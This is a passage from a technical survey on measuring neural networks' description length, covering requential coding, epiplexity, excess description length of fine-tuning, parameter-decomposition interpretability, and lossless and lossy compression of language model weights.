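The technique in steps 2 to 4 is called relative entropy coding. Suppose the student predicts heads with probability 0.5, the teacher predicts heads with probability 0.75, and a batch is 1,000 tosses. Sending a particular batch from the teacher takes 1,000 bits with the student's code, and would take 811 even with the teacher's own code. But the receiver can use any batch with about the right share of heads, and sampling from the student will eventually produce one. Sending the number of a suitable candidate takes about 189 bits, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher to the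 student.

Small steps reduce this much further. If the teacher goes from 0.55 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and the student catches up after each batch, the five divergences add up to only 39 bits.

Because the receiver doesn't know the divergence in advance, the number needs a code that works for whole numbers of any size. If the divergence at a given step is d bits, the message for that step takes on average at most

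d + 2 log₂(1 + d) + 5.21 bits.

With batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the last two terms are negligible. The student's description length is then the sum of the teacher–student divergences over all of training. It does not depend on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the data are. On a plot of both models' losses on real data, it is roughly the area between the two curves.

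Nobody could send a large model this way. For the single batch of 1,000 tosses, the sender would have to search through about 2^189 candidates. Splitting the batch into ten blocks of 100 tosses reduces the search to about 480,000 candidates per block, but raises the bound on the message's length from 209 to 327 bits. Decoding takes about as long as ordinary training, since the receiver generates only the chosen candidates. To measure a code length without sending anything, Qiu and colleagues draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They prove that an actual message's length would stay close to this sum, and they estimate a deviation below 1% for one model with 100 million parameters.

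The choice of teacher affects the code length. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps so that the student doesn't follow its random fluctuations. From time to time they also replace the teacher with a copy of the student and train it on real data until its loss is as low as the old teacher's. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The student isn't trained during this time, so the reset adds no bits. Better teachers could probably shorten the code further, so the reported lengths are upper bounds.

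### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on models with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens. The data were web text, split into either characters or word fragments, and small greyscale images. Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential code, which took more bits than the raw 32-bit weights. The requential code was also much shorter than the estimate from the area above the final loss, which is not a valid code.

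Quantisation was a stronger competitor. The best methods for rounding a language model's finished weights get down to about 4 bits per weight with little damage. Even on the assumption that this rounding does no damage, the requential code was shorter on all three datasets, though by less on the word fragments. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the requential code takes around 1 bit per parameter, or about 0.05 bits per training token. The number of bits per parameter falls as the models grow, roughly as a power law over the five largest sizes. Quantisation can't go below 1 bit per parameter, since a method that stores every weight separately needs at least one bit for each.

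Larger models also have shorter descriptions when the loss is held fixed. Qiu and colleagues calculated how many bits each larger model needed to reach the final loss of their smallest model. The number fell as the parameter count rose about a hundredfold, to a billion on the word fragments. A larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches that loss after fewer batches and needs fewer messages. The comparison is therefore between a small model at the end of its training and larger models early in theirs, before they reach their own lower final losses.

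Qiu and colleagues got the same result by averaging the predictions of one, two, four or eight models. The models in an ensemble all train on the same batches from different random starts, so one stream of messages describes them all, and the ensemble reaches a given loss in fewer bits than a single model. If we had to encode the parameters directly, each added model would instead require more bits. But the receiver of a larger model or ensemble also does more computing, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that this accounts for part of the reduction in bits. They think small models might compress further if a larger model helped to encode their training data.

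The requential code describes the student, which is an approximate copy of the original network. The student learned from the teacher's samples and predicts slightly worse than the original. Rounding a network's weights also produces an approximate copy, so the comparison with quantisation is fair. But compressing a given network with the requential code requires training a student from it, which takes far longer than rounding. The code also never gets shorter during training, so it still includes anything the student learned early and later forgot. Qiu and colleagues regard removing the bits for forgotten information as an open problem.

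### Epiplexity

Ordinary MDL treats the bits needed to describe the model as a penalty. Finzi and colleagues instead use the length of the best model's description to measure how much there is to learn from a dataset.

Their definition is a two-part code with a time limit. Among all programs P that can evaluate and sample a distribution over the data X within T steps, take the one that minimises

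|P| + the expected value of −log₂ P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of this best program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term, the bits still needed for the data, is their time-bounded entropy. A fair coin has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it, and a great deal of entropy. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

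The time limit matters because some data are simple only to an observer with unlimited computing time. A cryptographic random number generator stretches a short seed into a long string. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is small, since the generator and the seed reproduce it. But no fast program can tell it from coin tosses, and Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to such programs it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but this proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and guarantees only an amount that grows with the logarithm of the data's length. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

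One experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on 100 million tokens per rule to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given its random starting state.

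| Rule | New value of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | falls quickly, then stays flat | low | low |
| 30 | left, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | does not fall | high | low |
| 54 | the cell itself, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | falls slowly throughout | medium | high |

Under rule 15, an even number of steps shifts the row sideways, which a network learns at once. Rules 30 and 54 use the same formula with two cells swapped, so programs for them are equally short. Yet the transformers learned nothing about the outcome of rule 30, while they kept learning more about rule 54. In all three cases the starting row completely determines the final row, so an observer with unlimited time would see no randomness. The rules are very different for an observer with limited time, but neither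 ordinary entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes them.

Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough compute to simulate all 48 steps can still predict much of the result by learning how these patterns behave. In a further experiment, Finzi and colleagues also let networks write out the intermediate rows. With little compute, predicting the final row directly gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule itself. The extra structure learned with less compute was a set of shortcuts, which became unnecessary once the network had enough compute for the full calculation.

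This drop also shows how uncertain the measured values are. If nobody had tried the step-by-step networks, rule 54 would have seemed to have high epiplexity at every budget. The definition refers to the best of all programs, while the experiments search only among networks trained in particular ways. Any total they find is an upper bound on the shortest possible total. But the model and data parts of that total don't bound the corresponding parts of the shortest one, because a better program could be much shorter or much longer than the network.

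Finzi and colleagues measure the model's length with either the requential code or the area above the final loss. The area is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order. With the requential code and 5 billion tokens of each kind, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. Given enough computation, chess games had more epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than after them, presumably because working back from a position to the moves requires a better grasp of the game.

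### What fine-tuning adds

A description of training can start from any network that the sender and receiver share. If they share a pretrained language model, the message only has to cover what further training adds. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use this to ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had. The difference matters for safety because bringing out a hidden ability takes less data and computing power than teaching a new one, so people with little of either could do it.

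Their measure is

excess description length = prequential length of the n training labels − n × (the final model's average loss on test data).

The prequential regret subtracts the loss on the training labels instead, and it can give the opposite result from the excess description length. If a network has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes, its training loss is close to zero, so its regret is at least about 166,000 bits, and the weights do contain those bits. Its excess description length should be about zero, because nothing it memorised helps it predict new labels.

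Donoway and colleagues state that the expected value for random labels is exactly zero, but this assumes that the test loss stays at log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per label. An overconfident network that gave 90% probability to one class on every new image would average about 5.9 bits, and its excess description length could then be well below zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data, and they note that training for too long can violate this condition. Like the regret, excess description length is a difference between two code lengths, and no receiver could decode a model from it.

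Donoway and colleagues also argue that one label can carry many bits. This is true only when the label is surprising. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules and receives a yes-or-no answer that only one of them predicts. The answer rules out all the others, so the learner gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits about the rule. The answer had probability 1/1,024, so it also takes 10 bits to encode. On average, however, a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit about the rule. Donoway and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the average information about the rule can be as large as log₂ m, where m is the number of possible rules, even when the label has little entropy.

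Their conclusion about fine-tuning doesn't depend on it. If a pretrained model can already do a task in two ways, a single bit specifying which way the user wants improves its answers to every later question. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance, when it already had the ability.

Donoway and colleagues also report that when training brings out an existing ability, each additional example adds less excess description length than the one before. When training teaches a new ability, the excess description length per example can rise at first, for instance because the model has to see several separate pieces of knowledge before it can combine them. Many fine-tuning methods save memory by training only a small set of parameters, and these methods fall behind full fine-tuning once those parameters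 have to absorb too much information. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for existing abilities, and at more than 1 bit for new ones. Teaching a model multiplication first made training on a later task that used it look like bringing out an existing ability, and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

These thresholds come from experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and Donoway and colleagues have no theory that predicts them. The values also depend on the training procedure, so they can be compared only if the procedure is the same.

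For small changes to a model, a simpler alternative does give a valid code. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap. A hundred 32-bit numbers take 3,200 bits, and a short random seed identifies the parameters they belong to. Anyone with the pretrained model could rebuild the improved one from the numbers and the seed without repeating any training.

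## Fifth view: describe the parameters each input uses

Every description length so far has been a single number for a whole dataset or network. Such a number doesn't explain how the network arrives at a particular answer. A language model that finishes a sentence about the colour of the sky probably doesn't need the weights it uses to close brackets. Researchers who take the fifth view therefore split the weights into components and describe, for each input, only the components the network needs. They want to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they use description length to choose among the endless ways to split the weights.

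### Describing activations

Researchers had already applied the same idea to a network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on while it processes an input. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each set of activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then states for each set of activations which directions to use and how strongly. With s directions in use out of D, and B bits for each strength, this second part takes at most about

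s · (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one layer of the language model GPT-2, a typical autoencoder uses 65 of 25,000 directions. At 7 bits per strength, that makes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits, though it also loses less accuracy. At the other extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. One direction would then always be enough, but identifying it would bring the total to 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.)

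A much shorter code needs no dictionary. If the receiver has GPT-2, we can send only the text, which takes less than 16 bits per token, and the receiver can compute the activations from it. But that code explains nothing, so shortness can't be the only aim. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that we can understand each direction without knowing which others are in use.

They also trained autoencoders on the MNIST digits and compared dictionaries that reproduced the images equally well. Dictionaries whose directions looked like pen strokes gave the shortest descriptions. Larger dictionaries contained nearly whole digits, and smaller ones contained fragments that were harder to interpret.

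Counting bits also limits feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general direction with several narrower ones. Suppose two features each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Adding a separate direction for inputs with both features reduces the average number of directions in use from 0.20 to 0.19, so a penalty on that number favours the split. But the split lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the two features occurred together in 8% of inputs, the split would instead shorten the description, from 0.938 to 0.685 bits.

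All this describes what a network computes on some data, but the dictionary doesn't have to match the network's weights. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, larger dictionaries can still sort its outputs into ever finer categories, even though no parts of the layer correspond to them.

### Splitting the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of C vectors of the same length, called components. In their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, the components must add up to the original weights, the network must need only a few of them for any one input, and each component must be simple.

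They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix has rank one if it responds to a single pattern in its input and always produces the same pattern of output, only stronger or weaker. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The description length for one input is then

Σ (log₂ C + α · rank), summed over the components in use.

The first term identifies the component. The second adds α bits for each unit of rank, where α is the precision with which the sender states how much each rank-one piece affects the output. Two rank-one pieces that always occur together take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α as a single component of rank two. If they rarely occur together, merging them lengthens the description, because the sender then has to describe both whenever the network uses either. The best split is one component containing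 the whole network when α = 0, and only rank-one components when α is very large. Braun and colleagues leave α as a setting that controls how fine the split is.

Gradient descent can't minimise this formula, because neither the number of components in use nor their rank changes smoothly with the weights. The method uses three loss terms instead.

1. To make the components add up, it penalises the squared difference between their sum and the original weights.
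2. To keep the number in use small, it estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, and runs the network with only the most influential ones. It penalises any difference from the original output. The researchers choose beforehand how many components to keep.
3. To keep components simple, it breaks each matrix into rank-one pieces of different strengths, raises the strengths to a power below 1, and adds them up for the components in use. Many weak pieces then incur a larger penalty than a few strong ones.

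Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they could identify. The simplest one compresses five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. It uses one column of its weight matrix for each feature, so the method should find five components, one per column. Standard matrix factorisations can't find these five, since they split a rank-two matrix into at most two components. The method recovered the five columns with almost exactly the right directions, but made them about 11% too short. In a version with 40 features and ten hidden units, they were about 6% too short.

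A second network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. The method found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed a random half of the components but kept the ones that the input needed, the output usually changed little. But some components also helped compute a second function, more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

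The method was hard to use even at this scale. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the settings, especially the number of components to keep.

### Testing components by removing them

A split of the weights into components can make every description short and still be worthless. Suppose we create a low-rank component for each training input, and each component alone gives the right output for its input. We then add one more component so that they all sum to the original weights. The network needs only one component for each training input, but the split is just a lookup table of the training data. An ordinary two-part code would rule it out, because the sender would have to transmit the table. The formula above counts only the use of components, not the length of the dictionary that contains them, so it needs another way to rule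 out such splits.

Braun and colleagues therefore require the output to stay about the same when the unneeded components are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. The lookup table fails this test because leaving some of its other entries switched on would change the output. Checking every combination was impractical, so they relied on the gradient estimates.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made random removals part of the training. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory than full components. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict every subcomponent's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with g = 1 is left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be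 scaled to anything from zero to full strength. A further penalty pushes g towards zero. The number of subcomponents an input may use doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and the penalty doesn't shrink the weights because it applies only to the importances.

On the networks that compress features into a few hidden units, the lengths of the recovered columns were now within about 1% of the correct values. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an extra layer that passed on its two inputs unchanged. With 20 subcomponents available for that layer, the method used only two, the smallest number that can add up to a matrix of rank two. The older method failed on this network. The new one also worked on a network with three layers, though its results on the deeper networks varied with the random seed.

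Bushnaq and colleagues also overturned an earlier finding. In the network with 100 functions, attribution-based decomposition had split the output weights into roughly one component per function. The new method found that they act as a single component of rank 50, which the network needs for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a poor choice of how many components to keep. They were unsure which answer was right before they ran the new method, so for this matrix the experiment did not test the method against a known mechanism.

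### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They found that random removals were too weak a test. A split can do well on average even if particular combinations of removals ruin the output, because random sampling almost never hits those combinations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the most damaging removals and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. The more important a subcomponent is, the less the search may weaken it.

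The second change deals with a weakness of rank, which is that two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a matrix of rank one. In a theoretical example, 64 separate mechanisms form eight groups, and each group sums to a matrix of rank one. By rank, a split into eight pieces is already as simple as possible, and splitting the groups further wouldn't reduce the number of pieces in use on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to s · log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of positions in the text at which the network needs a subcomponent. This grows slightly faster than s. One subcomponent needed at 1,000 positions gives about 9,970, while two needed at 500 positions each give a total of about 8,970.

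The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices, containing about 28 million weights, but not the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position. Many respond to recognisable things, such as the word "it", line breaks, or conjunctions like "and" and "but". In the attention layers, subcomponents usually span several attention heads, which earlier methods had mostly treated as separate units.

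The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
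| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The description lists only the important subcomponents. A model built from these alone performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. It performs better when the subcomponents judged unimportant are also present at random strengths. This may be partly because the subcomponents were trained with random removals, but never with all the unimportant ones removed at once.

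Bushnaq and colleagues compared these results with those of transcoders, which replace a layer of neurons with a much wider layer in which few units are active at a time. With each method's usual training objective, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. But parameter decomposition is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce one layer at a time. The advantage disappeared when both methods had the same objective, although transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training objective.

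The results on feature splitting were clearer. When the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count than before. Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every entry in their dictionaries, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000. So requiring the network to tolerate removals does seem to prevent the method from producing ever narrower parts.

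Yet the split was not very robust to the most damaging removals of "unimportant" subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching for such removals, the model's predictions diverged from the original ones by 0.83 nats on average. The divergence rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 nats after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so these removals can make the model far worse than guessing.

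Bushnaq and colleagues think that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel out, but removing all those that shift the output down leaves an upward shift of 50. To stop the search from exploiting such noise in single inputs, they use the same set of removals for a whole batch of text. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a split should withstand the removals somebody would want to make, for example to erase some of the model's knowledge.

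They also edited by hand one subcomponent that is active in emoticons, which made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their approach.

### Grouping the pieces by description length

A mechanism may need several subcomponents from different matrices, so the pieces still have to be put together. Stochastic parameter decomposition had left this to the researchers' judgement. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the grouping into k components that minimises

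Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rankᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which the network needs any part of component i. This is Braun and colleagues' formula added up over a text. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in a group of its own, repeatedly merges pairs that promise a short description, and goes back to the point where merging stopped helping.

Consider two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, and let q be the share of one's uses that coincide with the other's. When there are many groups, merging the two shortens the description if

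α < q/(1 − q) · ½ log₂ k.

With 10,000 groups and α = 7, groups merge if they coincide slightly more than half the time. Raising α to 60 increases the threshold to 90%.

This is the only step that directly minimises a formula in bits, and it contributed little to the results. The individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret, so Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups and did not tune α carefully. The algorithm uses only coincidences at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism that works on one word in one matrix and on an earlier word in another.

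### Are rank and frequency measured in bits?

Describing a piece of a matrix takes more bits as its rank grows. A rank-one piece of an m × n matrix takes m + n numbers to write down, and each further unit of rank adds about as many. But α has stood for two different things. In Braun and colleagues' derivation, α is the precision, perhaps 7 bits, of one number that measures how much a piece affects the output. In the grouping formula, the term with α is the number of bits needed to write out the weights for someone who doesn't have the dictionary.

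These differ by a factor of about a thousand. In the language model, a rank-one piece has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in the larger matrices. At 4 bits per number, one of the larger pieces takes about 15,000 bits. If we used that as α, two subcomponents would merge only if they coincided more than 99.9% of the time, and almost nothing would be grouped. Similarly, identifying the 205 subcomponents in use at a typical position takes about 2,700 bits, but they contain at least 300,000 numbers. Choosing an α that produces useful groups therefore means choosing how much detail a reader wants, and the total is not the length of a message that contains the weights.

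The frequency penalty can also be derived in bits, as for the coin, with uses in place of tosses. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error each time the network uses it, so the bits needed per weight grow with the logarithm of the number of uses. Getting s · log₂ s requires counting the bits for the weights again at every use. That makes sense if each explanation has to be complete by itself, but a receiver who keeps the dictionary needs the weights only once. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error, and they tuned its size separately.

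So both quantities measure something that affects code length, but they make different assumptions about what the receiver already has, and researchers set their weights by hand. Rank also depends on how the network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues note that the same computation can get a higher rank when spread over two layers than when it fits into one. They speculate that a version of the learning coefficient from the third view might avoid this.

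### Describing the weights or the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a further problem, which even an exact count of bits wouldn't solve. They want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output, and they call a short description of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for that. Two simple subcomponents can feed into the same neurons, and because neurons respond non-linearly, the subcomponents' joint effect may be complicated. The list of subcomponents doesn't include that interaction. Neither do the diagrams that Bushnaq and colleagues draw of how strongly subcomponents influence one another, since nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Their first measurements suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been, but they call this far from definitive. They know of no general measure of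 how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and consider finding one an open problem.

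## Is any compressor for the parameters the right one?

Describing a network's parameters requires a code, and for any single network there is a code that describes them in one bit. To build it, we can put a 1 in front of every codeword of an ordinary code and assign the codeword 0 to the network we want to look simple. The new code still satisfies the Kraft inequality, and every other network takes only one more bit. We therefore can't conclude anything about a network from a short description length unless we also know where the code came from.

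To rule out this trick, either the sender and receiver must fix the code before training, or the message must include whatever the receiver needs to decode it. For the one-bit code, the message would have to include a copy of the network. If the sender picks the best of M codes that the receiver already has, naming the choice takes log₂ M bits, or 3 bits for eight compressors. Trying several standard compressors and keeping the shortest result is therefore harmless, as long as the list existed beforehand.

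### One matrix, several lengths

Even valid codes can give very different description lengths for the same parameters. Suppose a layer's 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix was made by drawing two thin matrices, of 1,000 × 10 and 10 × 1,000 numbers, from a known pseudorandom generator and multiplying them, so it has rank ten.

- At 32 bits per weight, the matrix takes 32 million bits.
- Rounded to 4 bits per weight, it takes 4 million.
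- The two thin matrices contain 20,000 numbers, which take 320,000 bits at 16 bits each.
- The generator's seed takes about a hundred bits, and a short program can do the rest.

Someone with only the finished matrix could find the thin factors by linear algebra, but to find the seed they would have to guess the generator and then try roughly 2^100 seeds. The starting weights of almost every network come from such a generator, so an untrained network has a very short description that no compressor working on its weights will find.

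No single code gives the shortest description of every matrix. The table compares the rank-ten matrix with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Code | Rank-ten matrix, bits | Identity matrix, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 32 million | 32 million |
| 16-bit numbers with compressed exponents | about 10.5 million | 9 million |
| 4 bits per weight | 4 million | 4 million |
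| 4-bit levels, then entropy coding | about 3 million | 11,400 |
| Non-zero weights and their positions | 16 million | 27,400 |
| Thin factors at 16 bits per number | 320,000 | 32 million |
| Program, with a seed if needed | about 100, plus the program | the program |

The identity matrix is a hundred times as complex as the rank-ten matrix under the code for thin factors, but almost 600 times simpler under the code for non-zero weights.

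### Lossless compression of language models

Language models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, 8 give the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size), and 7 give the mantissa (its leading digits). Lossless compressors for these files save space almost entirely on the exponents. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in recent language models, and puts their entropy at about 2.6 bits. For models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, *ZipServ* (2026) gives 2.57 to 2.74 bits, which would let a perfect code shrink the weights by a factor of about 1.51.

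*NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.69 to 3.35 bits for the exponents of several models. The signs and mantissas were almost incompressible, with 6.97 bits of entropy in the 7-bit mantissa. An existing compressor, ZipNN, reduced the model Gemma 3 1B from 2.00 to 1.33 gigabytes.

These savings have little to do with what the models have learned. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated the same entropies for random numbers from a bell curve. The exponents have 2.55 bits of entropy, and the whole 16-bit number has 10.46. In the largest groups of weights in a trained language model, Nemotron-H-8B, the exponents had between 2.58 and 2.70 bits, so the trained weights compress slightly less well than noise. The exponents of bell-curve noise are just as concentrated on a few values without any training, although Bravo and colleagues suspect that the training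 algorithm causes this concentration in trained weights. With a compressor of this kind, the compressed size depends only on the histogram of the weights, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network but leave its compressed size the same.

Patterns among neighbouring weights would be evidence of structure that a histogram doesn't capture. When Bravo and colleagues coded exponents in groups of four, the entropy fell by between 0.016 and 0.429 bits per exponent, which is less than 3% of a 16-bit weight. They also prove that grouping can never raise this entropy, because the calculation leaves out the codebook that lists the groups. A small fall therefore doesn't show that there is a pattern.

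Another of their proofs, which comes close to the one-bit trick, shows that cutting a sequence of exponents into chunks and giving each chunk its own ideal code never makes the encoded data longer. If each chunk is a single exponent, each code has only one symbol and the encoded data take no bits, because the codebooks contain everything. Bravo and colleagues avoid this error by counting the codebooks as part of the file. For one image-and-text model, using a separate codebook for every chunk reduced the exponents to 36.1% of their original size, while sharing codebooks between similar chunks reduced them to 35.4%.

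A code fixed beforehand can also use far more bits than necessary if the data come from a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example in which the exponents come from a distribution where very large values are fairly common. The ideal code for that distribution uses 2.9 bits per exponent, while the ideal code for a bell curve uses 80 million, because a bell curve gives large values almost no probability. Practical codes reserve one codeword to mark that an unusual exponent follows in full. With this precaution, their code for a bell curve needs only 3.9 bits per exponent.

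Comparisons between models can depend on the number format. *Huff-LLM* (2025) found that the OPT and Vicuna models compressed notably less well than other families when stored in FP16, which has a shorter exponent and a longer mantissa than BF16. In BF16, all the families compressed about equally well. A complexity ranking based on the FP16 result would therefore partly reflect how the format divides up its bits.

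The compressed size depends more on what the receiver already has. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) applied similar methods to the differences between successive checkpoints of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Later in training, these differences compressed to as little as 38% of their original size, compared with about two thirds for the weights of a typical model. The later weights are partly predictable from the earlier ones, but only a receiver that has the earlier ones can use this.

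### Compressors that allow some error

Lossy compressors drop the digits that hardly affect the network, which raises the loss slightly. They differ in what other regularities they can exploit.

**Quantisation with entropy coding** rounds each weight to one of a few levels and gives common levels short codewords. It works well when the network still performs well after rounding and most weights fall on a few levels. Like a lossless code, it ignores a weight's position in the matrix, so the rank-ten matrix still takes about 3 million bits. Rounding alone needs at least one bit per weight. Entropy coding can bring the average below that, but only if nearly all the weights share one level.

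**Pruning** sets unimportant weights to zero and transmits the rest with their positions. If 5% of a million weights remain, their positions take about 286,000 bits, more than the 200,000 bits for their values at 4 bits each. Pruning doesn't shorten the description of a network that spreads its computation evenly over all its weights, even if those weights follow a regular pattern.

**Low-rank factorisation** compresses matrices that are products of thinner ones. It fails on the identity matrix and on any other matrix that acts in a simple way on many independent directions.

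**Random subspaces**, which Blier and Ollivier also tried, restrict training from the start. A seed generates the starting weights and the directions in which they may move, so only the coefficients need many bits. This works if the subspace contains a good solution to the task. It can't compress a normally trained network, because a random subspace with 1,000 dimensions captures, on average, only a thousandth of the squared length of an arbitrary change to a million weights.

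**Learned mixture priors** treat the weights as draws from several bell curves, which are adjusted along with the weights during training. A narrow curve at zero acts like pruning, and narrow curves elsewhere act like quantisation, so this method includes two of the others. The message must also include the curves' parameters. Given the curves, the code treats each weight independently, so it misses any pattern in how the weights are arranged.

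A code can also exploit repetition. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a small programming language with loops and translate its programs into networks. Their code writes the weights as a bit string and can replace a repeated passage with one copy and a count, whereas quantisation would use the full number of bits for every copy. A program with L statements and V variables, whose values never exceed B, becomes a network whose description length grows no faster than L³V² ln B. A program of a few lines can check whether a number is prime, so the description length of its network grows only with the logarithm of the largest number it handles.

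### The invariance theorem

Since naming one of eight compressors takes 3 bits, we might try to put every possible compressor on the list. Kolmogorov complexity amounts to doing this. The sender transmits a decompression program followed by the compressed file, and a fixed general-purpose language runs the program. For any computable code with lengths L(x), the complexity K(x) of an object x therefore satisfies

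K(x) ≤ L(x) + c,

where c is the length of the decompressor and does not depend on x.

The invariance theorem applies the same reasoning to the choice of language. For any two universal languages, 1 and 2, there is a constant c such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < c for every x.

Any two universal programming languages can each run an interpreter for the other, so a program written in one takes at most an interpreter's length more in the other. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is therefore the same in every such language up to a constant, and no computable code can beat it by more than a constant. This is the best available argument that parameters have a complexity independent of the compressor.

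The importance of the constant depends on its size relative to what we want to measure. Suppose an interpreter takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That hardly matters for a network that takes a billion bits. But the evolved network for aⁿbⁿ took only 139 bits in the code that writes weights as fractions, so a change of language could alter its complexity by a factor of several hundred. Comparisons are even less secure, because another language may reverse the order of two networks whose complexities differ by less than twice the constant.

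The order in which we choose the languages and the sequence also matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that if we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference "can be literally anything". A trained network is one fixed object, so the theorem does not exclude the one-bit trick. It implies only that an interpreter for a language with our network built in is long when written in some other language.

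### Universal codes for Transformers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether a code for a network's weights can have the same guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest total for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. Up to a constant, the shortest total for labels Y, given inputs X, is then

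the minimum, over all computable functions f, of K(f) − log₂ P(Y | X, f).

For every computable function f, such a code must give at least one setting of the weights that computes f a codeword no longer than K(f) plus a constant. The other settings that compute f may have codewords of any length.

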